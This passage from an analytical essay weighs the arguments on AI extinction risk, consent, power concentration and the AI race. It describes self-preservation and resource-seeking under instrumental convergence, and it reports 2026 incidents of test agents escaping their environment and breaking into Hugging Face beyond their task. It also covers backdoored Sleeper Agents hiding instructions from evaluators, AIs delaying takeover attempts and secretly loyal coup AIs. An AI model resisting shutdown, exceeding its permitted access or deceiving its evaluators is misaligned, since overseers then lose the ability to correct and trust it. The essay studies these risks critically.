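That is a strong reason to think a superintelligence could have the wrong goals without anyone noticing. But it doesn't show that the wrong goals are more common than the right ones among systems that behave well, so "very likely" is stronger than the evidence supports.

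### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful to all of them. Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its best-known statement. *Instrumental Convergence*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the agents to drivers who are going to different places but nearly all need fuel.

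Suppose a superintelligence's only goal is to make accurate weather forecasts. It can't make them if people switch it off, and it will stop trying to if they retrain it to sell advertising. With more computers and sensors, it could make better ones. It therefore has reasons to stay switched on, keep its present goal and gather resources, although nobody gave it these aims. It also has a reason to stop people building a rival superintelligence, which might use the same computers for something else.

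The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to think that AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill us, and that it wasn't clear it could have any. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he counts these among the arguments that come to mind first and that pessimists answered long ago. MIRI answers that a system can be dangerous without feelings or desires. Stockfish has no feelings about its opponent, but it takes the opponent's pieces and changes its plans whenever something blocks them. MIRI expects companies to build more of this persistence into AI because customers want systems that can finish long and difficult jobs.

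A better objection is that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Money helps with almost any goal, but most people don't rob banks, because they fear prison, think robbery is wrong, or already have enough money. An AI system might hold back for similar reasons. For example, a system whose only goal was to book one flight would have little use for a second computer once it had the ticket.

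Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a superintelligence would probably have many strange preferences, not one modest goal. If even one of them could never be fully satisfied, more resources would always help. This makes it unlikely that a superintelligence would be content with what it had, but it could still have a strong preference against harming people that outweighs the others. Whether it would depends again on what training teaches it.

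The philosopher Will MacAskill thinks people could make peace more attractive to AI systems. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he proposed training them to be very risk-averse, paying them for their work and letting them sign contracts that people would keep. Suppose that owning 1% of the world's resources would satisfy an AI 95% as much as owning everything, and that it would get nothing if it tried to seize power and failed. If people offered it the 1%, it would not try to seize power with less than a 95% chance of success.

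This could work well for systems roughly as capable as people, but a superintelligence might be more than 95% sure of winning. Its developers would also have to make it risk-averse. That may be easier than giving it the whole of human morality, but it still means training a particular preference into it.

### Whether a superintelligence would win

MIRI suggests imagining, as a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who never sleep and think ten thousand times as fast as anyone else. In one week they would do nearly two hundred years of thinking. MIRI expects their better technology to defeat us, just as a modern army's would defeat an eleventh-century army. It accepts that having to run experiments would slow them down, but thinks they would find ways to need fewer.

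In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Geoffrey Irving (2026) argues that the abilities a superintelligence would need are very close to skills that companies already train for. Irving was chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute and had earlier worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises the abilities as hacking, persuasion, hiding thoughts, and planning and coordinating with other AI agents.

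The AI researcher Toby Walsh replies that intelligence isn't power. In The Free Press Journal's *Could AI Wipe Out Humanity?*, he says that an AI trying to cover the planet with factories would run into planning permission, lawsuits and public anger long before it finished. Those obstacles would stop an AI that announced its plans, but Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to hide what it was doing until nobody could stop it.

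The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case against the idea of a superintelligence that takes over. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world without becoming independent actors in it. They use "normal" to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend how to treat it. They expect the main effects to take decades, and they think existing institutions can keep AI under human control.

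On this view, power comes mostly from what people allow a system to do. A brilliant adviser with no bank account, no staff and no authority to sign anything can do only limited damage. If companies gave AI systems only the access they needed and monitored how the systems used it, even a very capable system might never be able to fight humanity.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on LessWrong, accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first but argues that this doesn't make it a technology like any other. Electricity also spread slowly, but power stations don't try to get around safety rules. The reply is right that slow adoption isn't necessarily safe. If hospitals and banks took thirty years to hand their work over to AI, they would have more time to notice problems, but they would still end up depending on it.

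Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore a good reason to doubt that a system starting with nothing could suddenly defeat humanity. It is less reassuring about AI agents, which companies deliberately give a lot of access because that access makes them useful.

### Only one attempt

Engineers usually learn from failures. Early aeroplanes often crashed, and their designers used the crashes to make later aeroplanes safer. Yudkowsky and Soares think this won't work for superintelligence because the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it.

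Testing can't fully replace that experience. MIRI compares it to choosing someone for a powerful office by giving them power in a board game while they know you are watching. A candidate who meant to abuse the office would play fairly. Similarly, a system that can't take over may behave differently from one that can, and people will only see how the more capable system behaves when it is too late to change anything.

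But developers could build up to superintelligence in small steps. If each system is only slightly more capable than the last, some would probably try to seize power while still too weak to succeed, and researchers could learn from those failed attempts. This reply is strong if researchers have time to understand each failure before the next system arrives, but much weaker if AI speeds up AI research, because the systems may then change faster than people can study them.

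It also assumes that weaker systems will make their attempts too early. Some probably will, because less capable systems often plan badly. The danger is that developers will train away the clumsy attempts and keep a system that has only learned to delay its attempt.

### Whether everyone would die

Even if all five premises are true, they show only that humanity would lose control. A superintelligence that took control might still let people live. Paul Christiano thinks it fairly plausible that AI would be at least somewhat kind to us, as people are somewhat kind to animals, according to the forum discussion *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly nice*.

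One participant in the discussion suggests that a partly misaligned superintelligence might value human survival just enough to spare us, since doing so would take very little of its resources. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, it could leave a gap that kept sunlight on the Earth and lose less than a two-billionth of the energy.

Yudkowsky answers that needing only a small share of its resources to keep us alive wouldn't give a superintelligence a reason to do it. A similar share of a $170 billion fortune would be about $77, and billionaires don't give $77 to every stranger who asks. The share might also be larger. MIRI expects that waste heat from a superintelligence's factories could make the Earth uninhabitable within months, so it would have to build much less here to keep us alive.

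The history of horses partly supports each side. Americans owned about 25 million horses and mules in 1920 but only about 3 million by 1960, because tractors and lorries had taken over most of their work. MIRI expects that people would likewise lose their place once they stopped being useful. But horses didn't die out, because some people like them.

*Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, replies that being slightly human-like isn't the same as being slightly kind. An AI that behaves well 95% of the time won't necessarily give us 95% of what a kind one would. An AI that liked friendly conversation, for instance, might get more of it from simulated people who never tired or complained, and so have no use for real ones.

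This is a good reason not to rely on leftover kindness, but it doesn't justify near-certainty that everyone would die. A takeover that left survivors would still be an existential catastrophe if people never regained control of their future, but the possibility of survivors lowers the estimated probability of extinction. Someone who thought there was a 40% chance of a takeover, and a 50% chance that a takeover would kill everyone, would put the probability of extinction at 20%.

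### The evidence from 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) puts the number at 700. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reports that they escaped their test environment, worked together and were active on the open internet for several days. METR investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

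The intrusion is good evidence for instrumental convergence on a small scale. The agents' task didn't require them to attack Hugging Face, but they broke into its systems because access looked useful. They also coordinated in large numbers without anyone's permission. But they were taking a test of hacking ability, so developers had encouraged them to break into computers, though not Hugging Face's. Nothing suggests that they sought lasting power, and people discovered and contained them, though a superintelligence might be much harder to detect.

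Anthropic disclosed later in July that its own models had broken into three real organisations during wrongly configured tests. These cases are stronger evidence of human mistakes than of the models' goals. They still matter because a superintelligence's safety would also depend on people configuring systems correctly, with less room for error.

In September, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision shows that a more capable model isn't automatically easier to control, but also that testers can find a serious fault and that a company will sometimes give up a valuable product because of one.

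Good test results are harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. MIRI describes Anthropic's "Sleeper Agents" experiment of January 2024, in which researchers trained a model to follow secret instructions. The model hid them during evaluations and worked out, rather incompetently, when to lie so that the company would release it. The experiment shows that a model with a secret aim could hide it from a test, but not that models develop such aims by themselves, because the researchers had planted the instructions. In NDTV's *1 In 3 Chance AI Will Kill Humanity In 10 Years*, the former DeepMind researcher Alex Turner warns that models may act differently when they detect that someone is watching.

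Encouragingly, automated researchers, which are AI systems that carry out research with little supervision, have mitigated ten alignment failures that people assigned them. This suggests that AI could greatly speed up the repair of known faults. The result doesn't show that AI can find faults nobody has described, or repair faults in a system more intelligent than itself. MIRI also argues that it would be unsafe to trust misaligned systems with work as complicated as alignment research.

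The companies' own system cards, the safety reports published with new models, often rate the risk of catastrophe as low, which is probably right for present models. The 2026 International AI Safety Report also found that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). Axios says that AI would first have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions and resisting attempts to shut it down. But the companies choose and mark the tests for products that they sell. A low rating for this year's model is also weak evidence about the safety of a superintelligence, because a superintelligence would have the abilities whose absence makes today's models safe.

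Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that no evidence could count against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If models misbehave, pessimists can say they predicted it, and if models behave well, pessimists can say that the models are hiding something or aren't yet intelligent enough. All three have a stake in the debate, since they run a company that its critics say will help destroy the world, but their objection still deserves an answer.

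Nobody can test the argument's conclusion without building a superintelligence, but its premises are easier to test. Researchers could give agents thousands of ordinary tasks and count how often they took access they didn't need. If more capable agents did so less often, even when they had no reason to think anyone was watching, that would be evidence against the pessimists. The events of 2026 don't show that trend, but they aren't a proper measurement either.

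### What the experts estimate

Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers several questions about the chance of catastrophe. The researchers gave a median 5% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI on humanity would be "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)", as The Texas Orator's *Our Final Invention?* (2024) reports. The median was also 5% for AI causing human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, but it was 10% when researchers were asked about this happening because people couldn't control AI.

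The last two answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all of them combined. The researchers asked different groups the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But a few extra words doubled the typical answer, which wouldn't happen if people were reporting something they had measured.

Evan Hubinger puts the chance of catastrophe within the next decade at more than 10%. Tom's Hardware quotes him admitting that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". According to Malwarebytes' *Will AI kill us all within the next decade?* (2026), he is worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that many people called his post fear marketing, because Anthropic was about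 to sell shares to the public. That explanation is hard to accept, since few companies attract investors by admitting that they don't know how to control their product.

Turner puts the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three. Irving says there is "about a 50% chance we all die" because of AI more intelligent than people, and that what people do in the next two to ten years will decide it. Glavred's *Угроза полного уничтожения человечества* reports that Irving used to put the risk somewhere between 10% and 90%, then decided that the honest thing was to take the middle. His 50% therefore mainly reflects how little anyone knows about the risk.

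Other forecasters give far lower numbers. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) describes a study that put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, based on 89 people, including "superforecasters" with unusually good forecasting records. It also cites nine expert forecasters who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. The philosopher Carissa Véliz thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth, but she concludes from the range of estimates that "we are clueless".

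### Why the numbers are judgements

An insurer can estimate the chance that a 40-year-old driver will crash this year because it has records of millions of similar drivers. Nobody has such records for superintelligences, so a forecaster has to decide which past events are similar enough to count, and different choices give very different answers. In the comments on *AI might kill everyone*, a forum post, one reader starts from the fact that a typical mammal species lasts about a million years, although none of those species ever built something more intelligent than itself. That lifespan gives a risk of extinction of about one in 100,000 per decade, and the reader's own guess is a hundred times lower.

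The forecasters' accuracy is also hard to check. If a weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it should rain on about thirty of them. Forecasts of extinction can't be checked this way, because extinction would happen at most once and leave nobody to score them. Superforecasters have good records on elections and wars, but they may not be as accurate about a technology unlike any before it.

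The estimates also depend on what people do. MIRI's figure assumes that governments don't intervene, and Turner said that his "depends on what we do next". If governments acted on a high estimate and nobody died, that wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong.

Finally, the chance that AI kills everyone within a given period differs from the risk of building a superintelligence, because it includes the possibility that nobody builds one in that time. Suppose a forecaster gives a 40% chance that someone builds a superintelligence within ten years, and a 10% chance that AI kills everyone in that time. If only a superintelligence could do that, these figures imply a 25% risk from building one. The superforecasters' 0.38% similarly includes the possibility that nobody builds a superintelligence this century. If they gave that a 50% chance, their figure would imply a 0.76% risk from building one.

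### How much risk the case for caution needs

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) argues that the worse a failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it, so showing that a catastrophe is unlikely isn't enough. A café owner can live with a 1% chance that the coffee machine breaks this week, but not with a 1% chance that the boiler explodes.

Price's principle doesn't settle how low the risk must be, because waiting has drawbacks too. In Bostrom's model, if safety work cuts the risk by a tenth each year, waiting is better for people alive today when the risk is above about 19%, or above about 8% with a more realistic death rate. If future generations count and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of causing extinction each year, the threshold falls to about 0.9%. Irving's and Turner's figures are above all three thresholds. The survey's median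 of 5% is high enough to justify waiting only if future generations count.

The case for caution therefore does not need a probability of extinction nearly as high as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. Their argument has six uncertain steps, counting the step from losing control to everyone's death. For a 90% chance of extinction, each step must have a probability of more than 98% on average, assuming the earlier steps are true. If each step has a probability of 90%, the chance of extinction is 53%. At 70% each it is about 12%, which still favours waiting in the more realistic version of Bostrom's model. At 50% each it is 1.6%, and an early launch would then be better for people alive now, though a later one would be better for future generations.

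## Consent, power and other objections short of extinction

A drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone has still wronged the people he passed, because he risked their lives without asking. People could make the same complaint about a company that launched a superintelligence it thought had a 10% chance of killing everyone, even if it killed no one. They might also object if an aligned superintelligence gave a few people permanent power over the rest or left most of humanity with nothing useful to do.

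### Agreeing to a risk

The heart patient in Bostrom's comparison chooses her own operation. Surgeons sometimes operate without consent, for example when an unconscious patient would die before he could wake up and decide, and then they have to guess what he would want. But they may not operate on a patient who is awake and refuses, even if the operation would be good for him. Humanity is more like the awake patient, since nobody can launch a superintelligence yet and there is still time to ask people.

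Supporters of AGI can reply that we all live with risks we never agreed to. People who live under a flight path, for example, never agreed to the risk of a plane crashing into their house, yet few of us think the airline needs their permission. The danger to them is tiny, they can fly too, elected governments set the safety rules, and the airline has to pay for any damage.

Suppose a plane has a one-in-ten-million chance each year of killing a particular person on the ground. A 10% risk of extinction over ten years is about 1% a year, which is 100,000 times as high, and extinction would leave nobody to compensate. If AGI were as safe as the planes, its makers, like airlines, wouldn't need everyone's permission, but governments would still have to set the rules. Rodriguez points out that each AI company now decides for itself what counts as dangerous, grades its own models and can change its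 standards whenever it likes. She says OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra even though safety testers had told the company they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

Jacob Coxon made a similar complaint from inside the industry when he resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. He had trained new models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, which he joined partly because of its reputation for safety. According to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*, he wrote that AI's developers sincerely think it might kill everyone by the end of the decade. In posts that Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces in Turkish, he called joining the race an arrogant gamble that nobody should start from a private company's office chat.

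Coxon found Anthropic's safety work sincere, but had come to believe that no company could build AGI responsibly without government action or a coordinated slowdown, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, replied the next day that "Jacob is correct here" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

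The resignation is weak evidence of how large the risk is, since Coxon had no more experience of superintelligence than anyone else. It matters more for the question of consent. Researchers who put the risk of extinction at one in ten can't defend themselves, as an airline can, by saying that the danger to bystanders is negligible.

### What counts as public consent

If building AGI required everyone's agreement, a single person could block it forever. The same standard would let one person block every airport and power station. A more realistic requirement is that most people agree, through elected governments or a vote.

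The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a prohibition on superintelligence until most scientists agree that it can be built safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports building it. Even if scientists agreed that a superintelligence would be perfectly obedient, the public could still refuse it because of what it would do to people's jobs or freedom. The Future of Life Institute's list of concerns begins with economic displacement, disempowerment and the loss of civil liberties, and ends with extinction.

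More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, religious leaders, and politicians of the left and right, had signed the Statement by the time the Center for AI Safety's newsletter covered it. But people sign a statement because they already agree with it, so the signatures don't show what the public thinks. The Statement also doesn't say how much support is enough, or whose support counts. If Americans voted for a launch and Indians voted against it, people in both countries would face the danger.

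Polls suggest that many Americans would not consent to building AGI for now. A comment on *Statement on Superintelligence* (plex 2025), a forum post, quotes a survey in which 64% thought superhuman AI shouldn't be developed until it is proven safe. Only 5% supported "the status quo of fast, unregulated development", though the low figure isn't surprising if the pollsters used those words. In the NBC exit poll of November 2026, two-thirds of voters said AI will harm society more than help it, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. But someone could give that answer and still accept a 1% risk of extinction in return for a cure for ageing.

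### The 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributes the win partly to anger about data centres. Opponents of data centres won 40 of 41 local ballot contests, but people can dislike a data centre for reasons unrelated to AGI.

Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) describes an August survey of a nationally representative sample of 1,000 adults, in which 65% opposed building data centres in their own communities, as did 52% of Republicans. Asked why, 28% of respondents mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Many of the others might have objected just as strongly to another large industrial site, such as a steelworks.

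It is also unclear how many votes AI changed. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that exit polls of thousands of voters found data centres were a major factor for more than half. But in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1%. Both could be right, because a voter can have several major concerns but decide on only one.

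For most voters, that concern was probably something else. Most of the about 80,000 people in the AP Voter Poll named the economy or the state of democracy as the country's top issue, according to Boston 25 News' *How key demographic groups voted in the 2026 midterms* (2026). The Straits Times' *US midterms* adds that the president's party usually loses midterm elections, and that voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

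Campaign spending doesn't settle the question either. Public First, which wants stricter regulation and is backed by Anthropic, spent more than $63 million, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won. Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation, spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won. NDTV Profit reports that many of those 41 were in safe seats and had hardly any record on AI.

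So the midterms are good evidence that many Americans want more control over the AI industry, but they don't show whether Americans would ever agree to superintelligence. Americans are also only about 4% of the people who would share the risk.

### People who would die waiting

Stopping AGI also affects people who never agreed to stop it. About 62 million people die each year, and some of them would accept a large risk for the chance of a cure. If healthy voters banned superintelligence, a dying woman who wanted to take that chance would have as little say in the ban as opponents would have in a launch.

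This is a good answer to anyone who thinks building AGI needs justifying but holding off doesn't. But suppose the only factory that could make the woman's medicine might explode and destroy the town around it. She has a strong reason to want it running, and the town ought to listen to her. She still has no right to start it without asking the neighbours. If they refuse, they fail to save her, whereas she would endanger their lives by starting it.

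Some philosophers think failing to save someone is as bad as killing them. For them, consent matters only if asking people leads to better decisions. For everyone else, the deaths AGI might prevent are a reason to give the old and the sick a say in the decision, rather than let companies make it alone.

### Ruling without anyone's help

Even dictators need other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, but the attempt collapsed within three days, partly because members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. Rulers also depend on workers to produce what they tax, which gives them a selfish reason to keep people healthy and educated.

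Rulers depend on other people's cooperation, and AGI could remove this check on their power. If machines did the policing, administration and other work, a ruler could ignore a strike and wouldn't have to worry about soldiers changing sides. Alignment could make the problem worse, because a system that reliably does what its owner wants would also reliably help with a coup. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that people could secretly make an AI system loyal to them, and that the system might then build the same loyalty into its successors.

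Goertzel's answer is to give many people access to powerful AI so that nobody can use it to dominate the rest. This could arm criminals, and access would protect people less if a few companies own most of the computers. For example, a citizen with one AI lawyer would be badly outmatched by a government that could run a million.

Competition between several companies or countries would protect people better, as long as none of them got far ahead. It could stop one ruler from controlling the world, but it wouldn't necessarily protect people from their own government, since rival dictatorships can exist side by side for decades.

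Others hope AI will create so much wealth that sharing it costs almost nothing. If AI made the world economy twenty times as large and the AI's owners gave away 5% of the total, everyone could have today's average income without working. Most people would be much richer. But they would depend on the owners to keep paying them, and if the payments stopped, they would have no work to withhold in protest.

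### Losing influence step by step

People could also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on human participation. Businesses need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and films and songs need human artists and audiences. As AI takes over these roles, the institutions have less reason to serve people.

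Suppose a bank uses AI to recommend which loans to approve, and its staff check every recommendation. A rival lets its AI approve loans by itself and answers customers in two minutes instead of two days. The first bank loses business until it drops its checks too. Later, its directors find that their AI adviser makes better decisions than they do, so they start approving whatever it suggests. Each step is voluntary and makes sense at the time, but in the end no human is really running either bank.

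A government could also come to depend less on its citizens. Suppose a country gets 60% of its revenue from taxes on wages. If a town and a data centre need the same water, the town matters more to the treasury. Once AI does most of the work, taxes on wages might bring in only 5% of revenue, and the data centre's owners could use their profits to lobby for laws that favour it further. Citizens might still be able to vote, but they would depend more and more on AI systems for news, advice and the work of government.

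This argument weakens the hope that competition will keep people safe, because competition pushes the banks and governments to hand over control. Aligned AI wouldn't necessarily prevent this loss of control either, since each system could faithfully serve its own customer, as the banks' systems do, while people as a whole lost influence.

Most pensioners no longer work, but in many countries they have a lot of political power because they vote and own property. If people kept their votes and owned shares in the AI economy, they might keep their influence too. But pensioners live among workers and soldiers who expect to grow old themselves and would object if a government took pensions away. People in an economy run by machines wouldn't have that protection.

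Nobody knows how quickly this could happen, or whether people would notice in time to stop it. Some voters already have a similar worry. Mills quotes Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in 2026, as saying they felt the world was "less and less in their control". Their victories over data centres suggest they still had a good deal of control over what companies could build near their homes.

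### Work and meaning

Many people get more from their jobs than money. A nurse may be proud that her patients need her, and she would lose that if machines gave them better care. She would also lose her income, unless her country found another way to support her.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) sets the money problem aside and asks what people would do all day if alignment and politics had gone well and technology could do almost anything. He thinks the problem extends beyond jobs to what people do in their free time and at home. People exercise partly to get fit, for example, so they would have less reason to do it if a pill worked as well. Parents might even wonder whether they should step aside if a robot were better at bringing up their children.

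His hopeful answer is that people could enjoy themselves far more than we do now, and have richer experiences of art, nature and each other. They could do things for their own sake, or set themselves artificial goals, as golfers do when they agree not to carry the ball to the hole. Some purposes would also still need a particular person, as when a friend wants you at her wedding.

Chess supports his view, since millions of people still play even though computers have been better than the best humans since the late 1990s. But chess players were never needed in the way that nurses are, and an artificial goal may be a poor substitute for helping someone who would otherwise suffer. Still, a nurse who cares about her patients can hardly want them to stay ill so that she can keep feeling needed.

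The loss of meaning is therefore a weak reason to reject a technology that could save millions of lives a year. It is a better reason to introduce the technology slowly and let communities choose how much of it they use, which they could do only if they still had enough power to refuse.

### The burden of proof

Most arguments for AGI assume that general intelligence is worth having more of. *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (Klotz, 2026) questions this assumption using evidence from evolution. Humans have existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted over 450 million without anything like general intelligence. The best survivors of mass extinctions tended to be small animals with varied diets, and there is no evidence that intelligence helped. Mammals with larger brains are more likely to be endangered because they have longer pregnancies and fewer young. Humans also seem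 to be the only species that has invented ways to wipe itself out, such as nuclear weapons.

Klotz thinks this danger comes from general intelligence itself, which lets a species change the world in ways the species can't fully predict, so even an aligned AGI would have the same problem. He thinks the burden of proof should be on AGI's builders to show that the risks are manageable, but he doesn't conclude that governments should ban it. He adds that if AGI might be conscious, its makers would have duties to it like those of parents, including asking whether it would have a good life.

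The comparison with horseshoe crabs is unfair, because they are a group of species, many of them extinct, while *Homo sapiens* is a single species. It is also the only one with general intelligence, and we don't yet know how long it will last. Klotz accepts that his evidence is only suggestive. He thinks the best objection is that intelligence can prevent extinction, for example by deflecting an asteroid. He replies that intelligence has created dangers faster than ways to prevent them. That seems right so far, since most of the danger is now man-made.

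But if people had always reasoned this way, they might never have taken up farming. Farming led to cities, science and eventually nuclear weapons, and no early farmer could have shown that the risks were manageable. Writing, printing and universities also made people better at solving problems of every kind, so the same worry applies to them. Without these inventions, about half of all children would probably still die before they grew up.

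A narrower rule would put the burden of proof on builders only when a single failure could permanently harm everyone. It would have allowed Jenner's smallpox vaccine, because he could try it on a few people and stop if it hurt them. It would have applied to the first atomic bomb test in 1945, because physicists had worried that the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that it wouldn't. A stricter version of the rule would also have required them to assess the danger from the thousands of bombs that followed, which their calculation didn't cover.

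Biologists accepted a similar burden in 1974, when they paused some experiments in genetic engineering. They agreed on safety rules the next year at a conference in Asilomar, California, and then resumed most of the work. So the narrower rule doesn't have to stop a technology forever.

The rule would apply to superintelligence, which could kill everyone or make a dictatorship permanent, but not to most narrow AI. The builders of superintelligence couldn't be expected to prove that nothing would go wrong, but they would have to show that the risk was low enough. The people exposed to the risk should help decide what counts as low enough.

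## The argument that someone else will build it

A company could admit that it can't show AGI to be safe and still go ahead. It would say that refusing protects nobody, because a less careful rival would build AGI instead. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Somebody will build AGI whatever we do.
2. It matters who builds it first.
3. We are more careful than our rivals.
4. So we should build it.

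It also relies on an unstated premise, that our joining the race adds less danger than our care removes.

### Who uses the argument

In May 2015, seven months before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman told Elon Musk in an email that stopping humanity from developing AI was almost certainly impossible. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI.

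OpenAI reasoned the same way in its 2018 charter, but it made the unusual promise to stop competing and help if a careful project that shared its values came close to AGI first. In 2025 the company changed its safety framework so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, as Rodriguez explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI said it would announce any such change and stay more protective than the competitor.

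Anthropic warned in June 2026 that a company slowing down alone could make the world less safe if less cautious companies carried on (The Irish Times, *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development*, 2026). On 30 November, Dario Amodei wrote that pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" and that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first" (quoted by the forecaster Eli Lifland in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026).

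The US government applies the argument to countries. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025) says that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. In September 2026, Trump rejected a slowdown because he feared losing ground to China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. This version of the argument depends less on whether Americans would be careful than on whether they are the right people to hold the power.

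### The race in numbers

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race to superintelligence or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a result worth 60. If one races alone and nothing goes wrong, it gets 100 and the other gets 10. If both race and nothing goes wrong, each gets 50. A catastrophe is worth 0 to everyone. Its probability is *p*, which is the same whether one company races or both do. All these numbers are invented. On average, our company gets:

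| | We hold back | We race |
|---|---|---|
| The rival holds back | 60 | 100(1 − *p*) |
| The rival races | 10(1 − *p*) | 50(1 − *p*) |

Suppose *p* is 20%. If the rival holds back, we get 80 by racing and 60 by holding back. If the rival races, we get 40 by racing and 8 by holding back. Racing is better for us in either case, and the rival reasons the same way. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both companies race and get 40 each, though they would get 60 each if both held back.

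At a risk of 50%, racing against a rival that holds back is worth only 50, so we would rather hold back too. But if the rival races, we still get 25 by racing and 5 by holding back. Each company now wants to do whatever the other does. Mutual restraint is stable if they trust each other, because neither gains by breaking it.

The change comes at a risk of 40%, where racing alone is worth exactly 60. Above that, we should hold back if we think the chance that the rival will hold back is more than 2(1 − *p*)/(3*p*). This threshold is two-thirds at a risk of 50% and one-sixth at 80%.

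Which game the companies are playing therefore depends on how high they think the risk is. On these numbers, a company faces a prisoner's dilemma if it puts the risk just above the 10% that Evan Hubinger gives as a minimum for the next decade, and a problem of trust if it puts the risk at 50%, as Geoffrey Irving does.

The companies may also disagree about the risk. If our rival believes it is 20%, it will race whatever we do. If we believe it is 60%, we can expect 4 from holding back and 20 from racing, so we race too, although we would much prefer that nobody did. Raising our estimate further would not change our choice unless we became certain that racing ends in catastrophe. Convincing the rival that the risk is above 40% could end the race.

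The threshold depends on the payoffs as well as the risk. If shared restraint were worth 80 instead of 60, racing alone would stop being tempting once the risk reached 20%.

### Whether AGI is inevitable

A company that stops alone has good reason to think others will continue. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and kept it for safety research instead of releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic began selling Claude the following March. In the same month, more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts asked every laboratory to pause training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months (Nautilus, *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*), but the leading companies kept going.

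David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, says that laboratories can slow down without anyone's approval, according to Hindustan Times' *Making AI safer is not impossible*. They can, but a company that does so alone may lose its customers and best researchers to rivals. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies described the same "intense competitive pressure" in an open letter reproduced in TheZvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei wants a waiver from competition law so that companies can slow down together without regulators treating it as collusion.

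A government is in a different position from a company. The Korea Times' *AI race needs a brake pedal* (2026) puts roughly 75% of the world's AI computing capacity in the United States, 15% in China and about 5% in the European Union. If Washington stopped its own companies, most of that capacity would no longer be used in the race. If Beijing also stopped its companies, about a tenth would remain. The claim that somebody will build it anyway is close to true if only Anthropic stops, doubtful if the United States stops, and probably false if both countries stop, at least for some years. It is therefore a poor reason for the two countries not to seek an agreement, although they may fail to reach one.

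### Whether China is running the same race

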